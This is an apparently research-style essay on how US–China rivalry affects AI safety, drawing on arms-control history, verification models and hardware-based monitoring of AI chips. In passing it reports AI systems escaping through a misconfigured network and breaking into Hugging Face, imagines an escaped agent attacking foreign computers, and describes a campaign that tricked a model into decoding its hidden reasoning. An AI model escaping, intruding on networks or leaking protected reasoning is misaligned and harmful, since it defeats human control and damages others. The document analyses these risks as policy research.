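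Other companies made commitments too. In his September essay, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, whatever other companies did. On 29 September, three days after Trump ruled out brakes on AI, leading companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the accord advocated steps similar to his own across the industry, and that Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators.

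So rivalry with China has not made caution impossible. The two pauses together lasted about 25 days, around 7% of a one-year lead, and neither stopped all of OpenAI's work. A company that far ahead of its foreign rivals can pause that long and stay ahead. But OpenAI paused after things had gone wrong, and a company willing to do that may still be moving too fast to prevent accidents.

### Competition between companies

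Commercial competition may account for most of the haste. In the September essay, Amodei warns of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes a gold rush in which OpenAI and Anthropic compete for dominance before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. It compares them to Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max airliner while under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Many people died as a result, though great power rivalry was not the reason for Boeing's haste.

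If Trump is right that China is at least a year behind, an American company that delayed a release by two weeks would lose very little ground to Chinese developers, but it could lose a good deal to another American company about to release a similar model. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards. It wanted shared standards so that careful companies would not lose out. Rival states face the same coordination problem, but most of the problem between companies would remain even if Washington and Beijing trusted each other.

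China still matters to the companies. Its models are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable, so the two countries compete for customers as well as for military advantage. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that American executives cite Chinese competition as a key reason for urgency. Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026) recounts that Amodei told CBS his "hardest dilemma" was that China or other countries might carry on while Western companies slowed down. He thought AI's military uses created a very strong incentive to get ahead. Executives have some reason to exaggerate this motive, since national security is a more respectable reason to hurry than revenue.

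A purely commercial explanation does not fit the events of September 2026, however, because company leaders asked for a slowdown and the two governments rejected it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* compares the dispute to the one between Oppenheimer and Truman. That comparison makes the companies seem more selfless than they were, since a business caught in a costly race can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Altman went somewhat further. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he argued that companies should start without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

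The two kinds of competition also reinforce each other. A government can end a commercial race to the bottom by imposing the same rules on every company. If it declines for fear of falling behind China, rivalry between states prolongs the race between companies. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Rivalry may therefore do most of its damage by preventing US regulation, even if the engineers who skip a test are thinking only about a competitor's next product. In that case, better relations with China would make AI safer only if the United States then chose to regulate its own companies.

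### Chip controls and the dispute over copying

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Amodei defended this policy in a January 2026 essay (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He argued that China is several years behind in producing the best chips in quantity, and he expects the decisive period for building powerful AI to fall within those years. In his view, selling China the chips would therefore help it during that critical period.

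Export controls on chips could make AI safer if they slow China down and American developers spend the extra time on precautions, but neither is certain. The Chinese model Kimi K3 is about 75% larger than the biggest model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, so the controls have not kept Chinese companies from building very large models. The controls may still have slowed these companies, but nobody can observe how fast Chinese AI would have advanced with unrestricted chips.

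Chinese developers may also make up some of the difference by copying. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which saves much of the work of learning how to produce them. In September the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, said distillation was common practice and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. In the summer of 2026, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and others signed a letter that also called distillation "a widely used technique" and asked policymakers not to confuse it with unlawful extraction.

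OpenAI has described in detail one campaign to extract its model's hidden reasoning, the step-by-step working that users normally cannot see. According to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026), the operators sent 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 accounts on 24 and 25 July. They copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to decode it, rather than breaking the encryption themselves. OpenAI traced the activity to a related group of more than 15,000 users and had stopped it by 28 July. From 20 November its terms explicitly prohibited anyone from using its models to train competing systems.

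If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones, a slowdown in America would slow them too, and a pause would shrink the American lead less than it seems. But American companies could then do little to lengthen their lead by working faster, because Chinese developers would benefit from every advance. A distilled model may also have the original's abilities without its safeguards. These are inferences, because outsiders do not know how much the leading Chinese models depend on distillation.

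The effect on mistrust is easier to see, at least in what officials say. Washington presents chip controls and bans on extraction as protection, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back. Lizzi C. Lee, a researcher quoted by Business Standard, thinks neither country wants to depend on a technology the other controls. This is a clear case of Jervis's security dilemma. In September, Amodei called for cooperation with China on safety and continued limits on chips, and the state-run newspaper Global Times described his plan as a "Cold War playbook". The limits on chips gave Beijing an easy reason to dismiss the whole proposal.

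The copying dispute could also make safety research harder. A company that fears its model will be copied has good reason to hide how the model reasons, but outside researchers may need that information to find out whether the model is deceiving people. OpenAI made a small move towards openness in November, when it decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though competitors could learn from the figures.

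### The argument for keeping a lead

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously still want the United States to stay ahead. Semafor summarises Amodei's view in January as a demand that democracies move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can stop AI development everywhere, so someone will build very powerful systems.
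2. If an authoritarian state builds them first, it could use them for repression at home or domination abroad.
3. A careful developer that is ahead can afford to spend time on safety, while one that is behind cannot.
4. The careful side should therefore get ahead, and then use part of its lead to slow down.

The third step matches the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's safety level rises with the size of its lead. In his November essay, Amodei adds that a leading company can raise the standards of the others. When one of Anthropic's safety practices attracts a recruit, he asks the recruit to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", so a company that leads in order to make AI safer also leaves less time to do so.

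A lead in AI makes people safer only if someone uses it to slow down and prepare. Trump wants to keep the American lead, but he does not talk about using it that way. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of preparation could greatly reduce the risk. Trump has estimated the lead at one to two years, so a slowdown that long could use up the whole lead if China continued at full speed. Amodei's plan avoids this only if chip controls or copying restrictions also slow China, or if China agrees to slow down.

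Critics object to the argument for opposite reasons. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump and thinks a slowdown would give up the advantage. Rendall and colleagues object to the race itself, because only one side can win and it might not be the United States. They also argue that a race could lead to war. It would encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, and both sides might expect to win a conflict because AI capabilities can't be counted the way missiles can. They add that if developers lose control of a superintelligent system, it will make little difference which country built it.

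Another difficulty with the fourth step is that each country can believe it is the careful one. Trump says China has no guardrails. Chinese officials can point to their own safety framework and to the American systems that broke into Hugging Face. If each government accepts the argument for keeping a lead and applies it to itself, both will race. The argument therefore needs evidence that one side is more careful, as well as a preference for its political system.

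### How much of the race is rhetoric

Several scholars think that talk of a race has itself become dangerous. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that even if nobody was racing, such talk could discourage careful discussion of safety and persuade other countries to start. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that claims of a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence went well beyond the evidence of what China was doing.

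Rendall and colleagues also wrote in 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. By contrast, a commission set up by the US Congress had recommended in 2024 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to get there first. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the situation resembles the missile gap, and better information about Chinese programmes might reduce the pressure to race without any change in Chinese policy. But a false belief that a rival is racing can also help to start a real race.

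*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines how people use the idea of a race to argue against regulation. In 2025 Congress considered, but did not enact, a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters warned that the country would lose to China without it. That year OpenAI told the American government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri, a law professor who teaches in China, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that removing safety rules helps a country win. He accepts for the sake of argument that countries want to win, but he thinks removing the rules would help them only if three assumptions held.

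A lead in AI may not last long. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that drops safety rules to gain such a lead gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage. But a small gap in test scores can still correspond to a longer gap in time, and in September 2026 Trump was claiming a lead of at least a year. Rapid diffusion also weakens the case for caution in one respect, because a careful country cannot stop a dangerous capability from spreading just by holding back itself.

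Abiri disputes the claim that rules slow developers down a lot. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, and he cites research on environmental regulation, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness. In 2026, however, OpenAI's own precautions slowed its releases and used a good deal of computing power. Safety rules for the most advanced models probably do slow developers down, so the better argument for them is that the delay is worth it.

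Abiri's case is strongest against the claim that moving faster makes a country more secure. Without safety rules, he argues, rivals and criminals get better tools for cyberattacks and propaganda, and later for designing biological weapons. Eventually both countries might deploy systems that neither can control. A government that removes safeguards to protect itself from China would face all of these dangers, whichever country was ahead.

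Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. This explanation fits the industry's lobbying in 2025 better than its behaviour in September 2026, when the heads of several companies called for a slowdown and the president cited the race in reply. The companies have not given up the argument altogether. More than 30 organisations signed the letter about distillation, which was mainly a plea not to restrict models with published weights and was titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*.

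### Whether catastrophe has become more likely

American leaders publicly cite China when they refuse to slow AI down, and some developers tie their safeguards to what competitors do in their company policies. The claims that developers have neglected safety specifically because of China, and that this has made catastrophe more likely, are inferences drawn mostly from what executives say about pressure and from the race models.

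The second inference depends on what developers would do with more time. Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because models could not yet deceive people or act coherently as agents. He compares studying their dangers then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so he believes an extra year now would be worth much more. If he is right, rivalry does more harm by preventing a delay now than it would have in 2023. Amodei runs a company with a stake in the answer, but his reasoning does not depend on that. OpenAI did use its September pause for safety and security work.

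Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. This is one person's judgement of the whole risk, and it does not separate out the part that comes from rivalry. Nobody has measured how much longer developers would take if the United States and China trusted each other, or how much safer each extra month would make the AI, and estimating rivalry's share would require both.

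The accidents of 2026 provide only limited evidence about whether rivalry between the United States and China is making AI less safe. The immediate cause of the September escape was a badly configured network, much as a missing filter may have been at Sverdlovsk. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access, a precaution it could have taken earlier. It might have done so in a less competitive industry, but there is no evidence yet that fear of China delayed the decision.

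## How mistrust prevents and undoes arms control

A company or a country that slows down alone gives its rival a chance to catch up. If the United States and China slowed down together, neither would fall behind the other, but each would want proof that the other was complying. The usual proof is inspection, but a government that distrusts its rival has good reason to keep the rival's inspectors out. The same difficulty has prevented or weakened many weapons treaties.

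### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating isn't enough to explain why rivals seldom limit their weapons, because a state can prove it is complying by letting the other side inspect. With enough inspectors, the other side would spot cheating at once and respond, so neither would need to trust the other. Yet governments rarely make such deals, even though they spent 2.2% of the world's output on their armed forces in 2016.

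Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than whether the other side is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how best to attack it. For an agreement to work, inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

In their model, if inspection carried no such danger, two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Suppose one could build a decisive weapon quickly and the other could respond only slowly. If the fast state broke the deal, perfect monitoring would leave the slow state no worse off than if there had been no deal. Until then, both would save the cost of arming.

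A small calculation shows how the danger of inspection can rule out a deal. Let m* be the lowest chance of catching a cheat that the monitoring state will accept, k the cost to the other state's security of each unit of monitoring, and b the value of the limits to that state. A deal is possible only if

k × m* ≤ b

Suppose b is 10 and m* is 0.6. If k is 20, inspection costs 12 and the deal fails. If k is 15, inspection costs 9 and the deal succeeds.

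Mistrust raises both m* and k. Suppose the monitoring state will tolerate at most a 10% chance of undetected cheating. If it thinks its rival has a 25% chance of trying to cheat, it needs to catch 60% of attempts, rising to 80% if it thinks the chance is 50%. The inspected state worries that its rival will exploit the information it gains. If full exposure would mean a loss of 50 in a conflict, and the inspected state sees a 30% chance of such exploitation, k is 15. At 40%, k is 20.

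| Chance the rival would cheat | Monitoring needed (m*) | Chance the information would be exploited | Security cost (k) | Total cost | Deal possible if b = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 40% | 20 | 0 | Yes, without inspectors |
| 25% | 0.6 | 30% | 15 | 9 | Yes |
| 25% | 0.6 | 40% | 20 | 12 | No |
| 50% | 0.8 | 30% | 15 | 12 | No |
| 50% | 0.8 | 40% | 20 | 16 | No |

A modest rise in either suspicion is enough to prevent the deal. Coe and Vaynman's own model makes the stricter assumption that each state knows the other's payoffs, so the monitoring it needs depends on how much the other would gain by cheating. Real governments have to guess at that gain, and suspicion affects their guesses.

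### The evidence for the trade-off

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. In captured recordings, Saddam Hussein and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. They had reason to worry because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam, and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, much as Acheson had dismissed Soviet alarm about NATO. Coe and Vaynman believe that without this trade-off between transparency and security, there would have been no war in 2003. They may be overstating its role, because a government that already wanted Saddam gone might have rejected any inspection result.

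Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have monitored the factories, as the Allies had done in defeated Germany, and France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspections would have shown allies as well as enemies how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

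During the Cold War, a proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, while the similar SALT I talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites, which by then had made missile silos easy to count. In the calculation above, if satellites supply 0.2 of the required 0.6, inspectors have to supply only 0.4. The cost is then 8 even with k at 20, so the deal succeeds.

The missiles covered by the INF Treaty moved on trucks, so satellites were not enough to monitor them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not safely accept them itself. The final treaty gave inspectors continuous access to far fewer places. At one factory, the Americans used a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals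 were resisting inspection to hide waste and incompetence rather than to protect real military strength. Better equipment and the change of mind in Moscow both lowered k, but it is hard to say how much each contributed.

These three rivalries account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Safer inspection would have prevented only some unknown part of that spending. The parties also disagreed about issues other than inspection.

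### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed partly over inspection. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, beginning with the uranium mines, and its inspectors could go wherever they needed. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once these controls were working.

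The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks before working out controls. The commission endorsed the American plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet consent the plan was never carried out.

Both m* and k were about as high as they could be. The United States wanted near-certain detection because a handful of hidden bombs would have been decisive in a world that had given them up. Stalin's closed state would have had to admit foreigners to its mines and factories, revealing its industry to the one country that had atomic bombs. The order of the steps also raised Fearon's commitment problem, since whichever side moved first would have had to rely on the other to follow.

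More trust probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and a ban would have left the Americans as the only people who had ever made one. He probably placed so little value, b, on the limits that he would have rejected almost any inspection terms. But the trade-off remained. In a 1951 report that Coe and Vaynman quote, the CIA warned that tougher inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also reveal more American secrets. Soviet diplomats made a similar point at the United Nations in 1959, after Stalin's death.

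### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 avoided the trade-off by omitting verification, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. In the 1990s the convention's members tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, after more than six years of talks. The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

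Both problems are severe for biological weapons. A weapons laboratory can be small and use the same equipment as a vaccine plant, so inspectors would need wide access. That access could expose a drug company's production methods or a government's research on defence against biological attack. About six weeks after Mahley's statement, The New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects, one of which had built a small germ plant from parts sold commercially. Inspectors might have had trouble telling such a project from a violation. Rivalry between great powers explains only part of the American refusal, because drug companies also need to protect their trade secrets from competitors in friendly countries.

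For the next 21 years the members did not negotiate on verification. In 2022 they put it back on the agenda by creating a working group on seven topics (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). The group failed to finish its report in December 2025, according to Guthrie (2025), and had to continue into 2026.

By late August 2026, negotiators in the Biological Weapons Convention's working group had agreed or nearly agreed 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The points still open included part of a passage on restrictions on transfers between countries. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group's last session under its mandate runs from 7 to 11 December, according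 to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*.

That percentage overstates how close the members are to verification, because the passages on it only concern what future discussions might cover. If the December session succeeds, the convention will gain new mechanisms for cooperation and scientific advice and an agenda for talks about verification, but it will still have no inspectors.

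### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, shows that rivals can manage the trade-off between verification and secrecy for a time. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. As the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains, each country could make 18 inspections a year at short notice. Each missile and bomber had its own identifying number. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

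The two countries agreed to suspend inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits. In a speech published by the Kremlin (2023), he accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russia's bomber bases with drones. "And now they also want to inspect our defence facilities?" he asked. He also complained that the United States was blocking Russian inspections.

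Putin's argument partly fits the trade-off, because war makes it more dangerous to let an enemy's allies onto an air base. But he set conditions that would not have made inspections safer. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine, and Britain and France to join the talks. Russia was probably also using the treaty as leverage.

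The United States retaliated by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections. It could still watch from space, but it lost much of its information about individual missiles. In its *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), the U.S. State Department could not certify that Russia was complying. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*, American officials had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. So the limits seem to have roughly held for three years without inspectors, during the worst relations since the Cold War.

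In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended. The United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Trump wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

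Putin's offer did not involve any inspectors, so the danger of inspection cannot explain this last step. American officials objected that the treaty did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons or China's growing arsenal, which the Pentagon puts in the low 600s and expects to reach 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to NTI's *The End of New START*. In the terms used above, b had fallen for the United States, because a ceiling shared with Russia is worth less to a government that expects to face a third large arsenal. A wider treaty would also be hard to check. A limit on every type of warhead would probably need intrusive inspection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), since many warheads are in storage rather than on missiles that satellites can count.

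The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* links the treaty's end to years of growing tension and mistrust. This is a fair explanation for the loss of inspections, but the rise of China seems at least as important a reason for the loss of the limits.

### The declaration of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". They also repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals.

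These words have been a poor guide to behaviour. The three governments, together with Britain and France, endorsed the same sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States broke off its talks with Russia after the invasion. China held one meeting with the United States in November 2023, then declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) adds that these five nuclear powers have been talking since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

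In Shenzhen, Xi gave a small sign of flexibility by not repeating China's usual demand that the two larger powers make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But by Trump's account, the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped building, and he called that "a hard thing to do". So far the three governments disagree about numbers and have not yet discussed who would inspect Chinese missile silos. China has never accepted limits on its long-range nuclear forces.

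### What inspectors could check in AI

An agreement to limit AI would have to cover something inspectors can find. The most advanced models need large numbers of specialised chips, which come from a few factories and run in large data centres. Inspectors could therefore count chips as they leave the factory, keep a register of where they go, visit the data centres, and check records of training runs.

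Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building part of the inspection into the chips. Each chip would carry a secure processor that could prove certain facts about how the owner had used the chip, for example that a training run had followed agreed rules. Like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory, the processor could reveal one fact and keep everything else hidden.

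Each country would have to trust the processor, and China might suspect that an American design contained a hidden flaw that would let the United States spy on its chips or disable them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the rivals design the processor together, or that each side's chips carry two processors, one made by each side, and stop working if the two disagree. They also suggest taking random chips apart. If inspectors checked one in every thousand this way, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 altered chips, and a 95% chance with a batch of 3,000. But a thief might need to defeat the protections on only one device to steal a powerful model, and random testing would probably miss it.

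Large data centres, like battleships, are big, slow to build and hard to hide, so a limit on their number might need few inspectors. A limit on what they do would need a great many, because the same chips can be used to serve customers, train a more dangerous model or do military work, much as aircraft factories between the wars could make civilian or military planes.

Inspectors at data centres could see AI models, the methods used to develop them and sometimes military work. An inspector cannot take a missile away, but someone with access to a model's weights could copy the model. Details of power supplies and security would also help a rival plan sabotage. Better monitoring technology does not necessarily solve this problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that a tool that reveals more about compliance may also reveal more of military value. Such technology helps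 most when it shows whether a state is complying with the treaty and reveals little else.

### Why an AI agreement might expire early

Gan (2026) asks in *Agreements Have a Clock* how long an agreement to pause AI could last. He starts from Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. In his model, one country leads the other by six months. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, but this help disappears as it closes the gap. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up.

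During a joint pause the gap in ability stays fixed, but both countries keep acquiring computing power, which doubles every six months. A follower that started cheating later would therefore catch up faster. If it started 24 months into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months to close the gap. The leader would have to discover the cheating and restart its own programme within that time.

To work out how much monitoring this takes, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 from cooperation, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1 from an open race. A cheat who gets caught in time ends up in the race. If monitoring catches cheats at an average rate of m per month, and w is the number of months available, the chance of escaping is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay as long as

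2.5 ≥ 1 + 2.2 × e^(−mw), or m ≥ 0.383 / w

Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher under cooperation than in a race. Gan assumes that each unit of monitoring, m, lowers this payoff by 27, so neither country will accept more than 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 units.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed | Most that either country will pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
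| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.056 |

After month 18.9, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. A two-month delay in restarting brings the end of cooperation forward to month 10.9.

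More evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, relying only on its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the standard price the two could never agree.

Gan chose these payoffs and prices for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The finding that an agreement can weaken while both sides obey it is more robust, because it follows from the growth in computing power. A treaty that limited new chips as well as new models would slow this weakening, but both countries would have to give up more.

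His results may be too optimistic, because the price of 27 covers only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves out Coe and Vaynman's security cost. If a country treats lost secrets as an extra charge for each unit of monitoring, the agreement fails from the first day once the total price passes 47. That would happen if the lost secrets were worth more than about three quarters of the resources spent on monitoring.

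The monitoring in his model also deters cheating without reliably catching it. At the start of the pause, a country that cheats has a 68% chance of escaping detection until it is too late. The threat of a race makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a government worried about extinction, or one that thinks its rival likes to gamble, would want a much higher chance of catching cheating. Limiting the chance of escape to 10% would require about six times as much monitoring at the outset, far more than either country would accept.

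A successful agreement could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, a race between the two countries carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and a two-year joint pause with safety research reduces it to 7%. This is based on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country reaches the most advanced stage. If the other country carries on to the same stage, the risk is 99% with a race and 79% with a pause. All these figures depend on an assumed 75% risk from a single country developing AI at full speed.

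### Whether arms control works only between friends

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is a paradox. States want it because they might fight each other, but that same hostility makes agreement impossible. Once relations improve enough for an agreement, the states hardly need one. The first row of the earlier table is a version of his point, since the states with the least to fear can agree without inspectors.

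New START's history fits this description fairly well. Russia and the United States negotiated it when relations were better and lost its inspections when they most needed them. In his 2023 speech, Putin contrasted the present with 1991, when the first START treaty came amid "growing mutual trust". The INF talks failed in 1983, when relations were very bad, and succeeded after Gorbachev had begun to improve them.

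Countries that distrust each other have sometimes still agreed to limit their weapons. Nixon signed SALT I, which limited American and Soviet missiles, in Moscow in May 1972, less than three weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships unloaded supplies. The two countries were arming opposite sides in the war, but they could count each other's silos by satellite, so neither had to admit the other's inspectors. The naval treaties of the 1920s also restrained countries that distrusted each other, notably the United States and Japan, for more than a decade.

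Gray also treats hostility as the only reason for arms control. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, and they would have been dangerous even if every leader had become friendly, because accidents could still happen and new leaders could revive the old quarrels. An agreement made when relations are good can also restrain states after relations worsen, as New START's limits apparently did after 2022. Wolfsthal, who worked on arms control in the White House, argues that agreements between the superpowers kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. That is hard to prove, because nobody can observe how the race would have gone without them.

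Another possible reply to Gray is that a frightening enough crisis would push even bitter enemies to agree. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* expresses doubt that false alarms during the Cold War did much to encourage agreement. In 1983, for instance, Soviet officials may have mistaken the NATO exercise Able Archer for preparations to attack. If false alarms about nuclear war did little to change governments' minds, an accident with AI may not change them either.

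Agreements between hostile powers have mostly limited things each side could count from a distance, and rivals have then competed in whatever the agreements did not cover. After SALT I capped missile launchers, both superpowers fitted more warheads to each missile. After the naval treaties, governments spent more on other weapons. The nearest equivalent today would be a limit on large AI data centres, which would leave developers free to find methods that get more from the same chips.

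War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. A country that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly of power has no such reason to settle for equality.

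## How rivals share warnings and safety knowledge, and when they stop

Rivals often withhold information about dangers they share, and sometimes they break off talks about those dangers over an unrelated quarrel. Yet warning a rival should be easier than agreeing to limit weapons, because neither side has to give up anything it owns or let inspectors in, and both may end up safer.

### What a warning costs

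A government that warns a rival about an accident also reveals its own weaknesses. Suppose an AI agent escaped through a flaw in an American company's network and began breaking into Chinese computers. A useful warning to Beijing would explain how the agent worked and perhaps which flaw it had used, and China could use that information to attack American networks before their owners fixed them.

Let p₀ be the chance that the rival mistakes the incident for an attack if it hears nothing, and p₁ the chance if it gets a warning. M is the damage such a mistake would do to the government deciding whether to warn, and E is the damage from what the warning exposes. That government gains by warning when

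(p₀ − p₁) × M > E

Suppose M is 100 and E is 3. If a warning cuts the chance of a mistake from 6% to 1%, it is worth 5, which is more than E, so the government sends it. But a rival that suspects a cover story may be only slightly reassured. If the chance falls only to 4%, the warning is worth 2, which is less than E, and the government doesn't send it. Mistrust also raises E, just as it raises the security risk of an inspection.

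Safety knowledge is awkward to share because it can make a dangerous technology more useful. The coded locks on American nuclear weapons, for example, made it easier to keep those weapons in Europe. In December 1962 a Pentagon official described the locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy the idea. When Chinese scientists reportedly asked for help with similar locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused. Sharing the general idea revealed little, but detailed help might have revealed how American warheads worked.

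AI has the same problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research but also helped turn language models into ChatGPT.

### The suspensions of August 2022

Talks can also end because one side wants to punish the other. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2–3 August 2022. China, which claims the island, responded on 5 August by cancelling three sets of military talks and suspending cooperation in five other areas, including climate change and illegal drugs.

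In one of the cancelled series of meetings, naval and air officers met to review dangerous encounters. Those meetings resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, after a gap of 20 months. China also suspended a military hotline, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to reopen it, but they have rarely used it.

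During the gap, in February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined. That June, a Chinese warship cut across the path of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait, about 140 metres away.

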